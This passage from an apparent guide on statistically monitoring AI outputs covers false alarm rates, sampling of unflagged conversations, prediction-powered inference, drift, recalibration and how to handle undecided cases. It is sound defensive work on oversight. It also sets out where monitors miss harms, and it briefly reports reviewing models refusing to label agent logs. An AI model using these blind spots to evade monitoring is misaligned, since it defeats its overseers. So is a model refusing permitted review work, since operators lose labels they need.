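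Madras and colleagues tested the procedure on AI systems that search for patterns in another model's behavior, such as a tendency to write long summaries of famous novels. Without statistical control, 40% to 95% of the patterns these systems reported were false on average, depending on the method. The researchers used half of the queries to find patterns and the other half to test them, then applied the procedure to the results. This brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but the systems found 36% fewer true patterns on average. A refined version, DISCO, recovered some of that loss by letting the number of candidate patterns depend on what the search finds.

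### Checking the conversations that raised no alarm

Reviewers who read only alarms learn how many are false but not what the monitor misses, so the operator should also have people label a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm.

For rare harms this sample has to be very large. In the example, only 22 of about 990,000 silent conversations are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. Finding none shows, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than 0.3% of silent conversations are harmful, so the monitor could still be missing nearly 3,000 harmful conversations and have a power below 3%. To show at the same confidence that it misses fewer than 100, reviewers would have to label about 30,000 silent conversations and find no harmful ones.

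Sampling more heavily where misses are likely makes better use of the labels. Suppose reviewers label a random 2,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring silent conversations and find three harmful ones. Each labelled conversation represents five, so the estimate for that group is 15. The operator still needs some labels from the low-scoring conversations, because a harm the monitor does not recognise at all will get a low score.

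The operator should also confirm that the monitor is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in monitoring from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer.

Two simple tests would reveal such a gap. The operator can send a few known harmful examples through every route into the system each day and check that the alarms arrive. It can also watch for a lack of false alarms. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate should raise about 100 alarms on 10,000 safe conversations, so a day with that much traffic and no alarms almost certainly means something is broken.

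### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are better suited to estimating how common a behavior is than to catching every case. However, the operator cannot use the raw share of flagged runs as the estimate. If 1% of runs involve misbehavior, an auditor with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate will flag 5.75% of runs, nearly six times the true share.

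Prediction-powered inference corrects this with a small number of human labels. An automatic judge labels a large sample of N conversations. People and the judge both label a smaller random sample of n, which shows how far the judge's count is off:

estimated harmful share = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

Here f is the judge's label and y is the human label, each 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The first sum runs over the large sample and the second over the small one.

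Suppose the judge marks 3% of 100,000 conversations as harmful. In a separate sample of 1,000, it wrongly flags 11 safe conversations and misses 3 harmful ones. The correction is (3 − 11)/1,000, or −0.8 percentage points, so the estimated harmful share is 2.2%.

The 95% interval is about 1.5% to 2.9%. If the operator had used only the human labels, and people had found 22 harmful conversations in the same 1,000, the interval would have been 1.3% to 3.1%. The automatic labels therefore narrow the interval about as much as 500 extra human labels would. A judge that disagreed with people on only four of the 1,000 would narrow it about as much as 4,000 extra human labels. A poor judge can make the estimate less certain than human labels alone, so the operator may need to give its labels less weight.

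Prediction-powered risk monitoring repeats this estimate as new traffic arrives. The operator first calculates an upper limit on the harmful share while the system is known to be working normally. After launch, the monitor updates a lower limit on the average share since launch and raises an alarm if that limit exceeds the original upper limit plus any increase the operator will tolerate. If the upper limit at launch was 2.9% and the lower limit later reaches 4%, the system has very probably become worse.

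The operator checks the lower limit repeatedly, so it should come from an e-process rather than an ordinary 95% interval. The result is valid even if the judge is biased, provided that people label a random sample from each period to correct for the bias. If they label only alarms, the correction will leave out everything the judge missed.

Automatic labels are also of little use for detecting very rare harms. Even if the judge's labels match human labels on all 1,000 conversations, the judge could still be missing a harm that occurs in 0.1% of traffic.

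### Watching for drift and recalibrating

Human labels arrive slowly, so the operator should also track numbers that are available every day, such as the alarm rate, the distribution of scores, the flip rate and the share of alarms that reviewers confirm, each broken down by topic. In the opening example, a rise in the alarm rate from 1% to 1.5% means 5,000 extra alarms a day. There are only about 100 harmful conversations a day, so an ordinary increase in harm could not explain the rise. A change in the system or in the mix of safe traffic is more likely.

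A fixed set of stored prompts and answers helps find the cause of an alarm. The operator first runs the monitor on the stored answers again. If the scores have shifted by more than the usual noise, the monitor has changed. If they have not, the operator sends the stored prompts to the monitored model and scores the new answers. A shift here points to a change in the model or its settings. If neither test shows a shift, the users' requests have probably changed.

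Even a small shift in scores can double the false alarm rate. Suppose safe scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives a 1% false alarm rate. If an update raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations, the rate rises to 2.1%, and the service gets about 11,000 more false alarms a day.

The operator should therefore recalibrate after any change to the monitored model, its instructions, its temperature or its hardware, and after any change to the judge. A safe way to do this is:

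1. Run the new version alongside the old one, without letting its alarms affect users.
2. Have people label a random sample of the new version's conversations, including high-scoring ones.
3. Set the threshold on part of the safe sample and check the false alarm rate on the rest.
4. Measure the power again on harmful examples, with answers from the new version.
5. Switch over, and keep the old version ready until the first human labels from live traffic agree with the test.

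If a provider changes the model without notice, the operator cannot prepare this way. Until the operator has a new threshold, it can send more borderline cases to reviewers, but it should stop quoting the old false alarm rate.

### Recording enough to reconstruct an alarm

A reviewer who opens an alarm a week later needs to know whether it would happen again. The log should therefore record the input, the exact output, the sampling seed, the temperature, the instructions, and the versions of the model, software and hardware. For the monitor, it should record the judge's version and instructions, every reading, the combined score and the threshold at the time.

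With these records, the operator can rerun the judge on the saved answer, say ten times. If the judge flags the answer every time, the alarm is unlikely to be due to randomness in the judge. If it flags the answer only three times, the case was close to the threshold. Seeded replay can then test whether the saved answer came from the expected model. A customer who cannot replay the answer can still save its text and rerun the judge on it.

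### What to do with undecided cases

Some cases remain undecided after all the automatic checks. The judge's readings may be evenly split, or a sampling test may reach its limit without a result. The reviewing model may also refuse to answer, as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did when Hall and Thompson asked them to label agent logs. The operator should treat a refusal as undecided, because counting it as safe would let through the material that the model refused to review.

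The best response depends on the probability p that the case is harmful and on the cost of each error. If letting a harmful case through costs M and blocking a safe one costs F, then blocking is cheaper than letting the case through when

p > F / (F + M)

A human review that settles the case is better than either ignoring the alarm or acting on it without review when the review costs less than the expected loss from each. If p is the probability that the alarm is correct, M is the loss from ignoring a correct alarm, and F is the loss from acting on a false one, then the review's cost R must be less than both p × M and (1 − p) × F.

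Suppose F is 1 and R is 0.3. An alarm from the monitor in the opening example has a 0.77% chance of being true. If the conversation may contain help with a weapon and M is 1,000, letting it through has an expected loss of 7.7 and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.99, so review is best. When the reviewers are busy, the operator should block the conversation. If the alarm is about spam and M is 20, letting the conversation through has an expected loss of 0.15, so a review is not worth the time. After the second check, the chance of harm is 41%, and the spam case is worth reviewing too.

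The operator has four main options:

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Harm would be immediate and hard to undo | Honest users lose answers they should have received |
| Delay | The action can wait, such as an AI agent's payment or file deletion | The queue grows, and urgent work stops |
| Resample | Noise in the judge is the likely reason for the split | More readings do not correct a consistent error |
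| Escalate | Both errors are costly and a better judge is available | Reviewers have limited time |

Resampling here means reading the same answer again. If the operator instead replaces a suspicious answer with a new one from the monitored model, the original alarm should still count towards the account's total. Otherwise an attacker could retry without penalty.

A delay needs a deadline and a default for when nobody responds in time. The default should be to cancel if an agent is about to delete a company's files, but it can be to send if a routine message has a small chance of being spam.

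False alarms do less harm when the response is mild. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions that steer an answer away from harm, stopping the answer, warning the user and, in severe cases, closing the account. An unnecessary instruction may make an honest user's answer slightly worse, but wrongly closing the account could stop that person's work. By the formula above, the operator can add an instruction at a much lower probability of harm than it would need to close an account.
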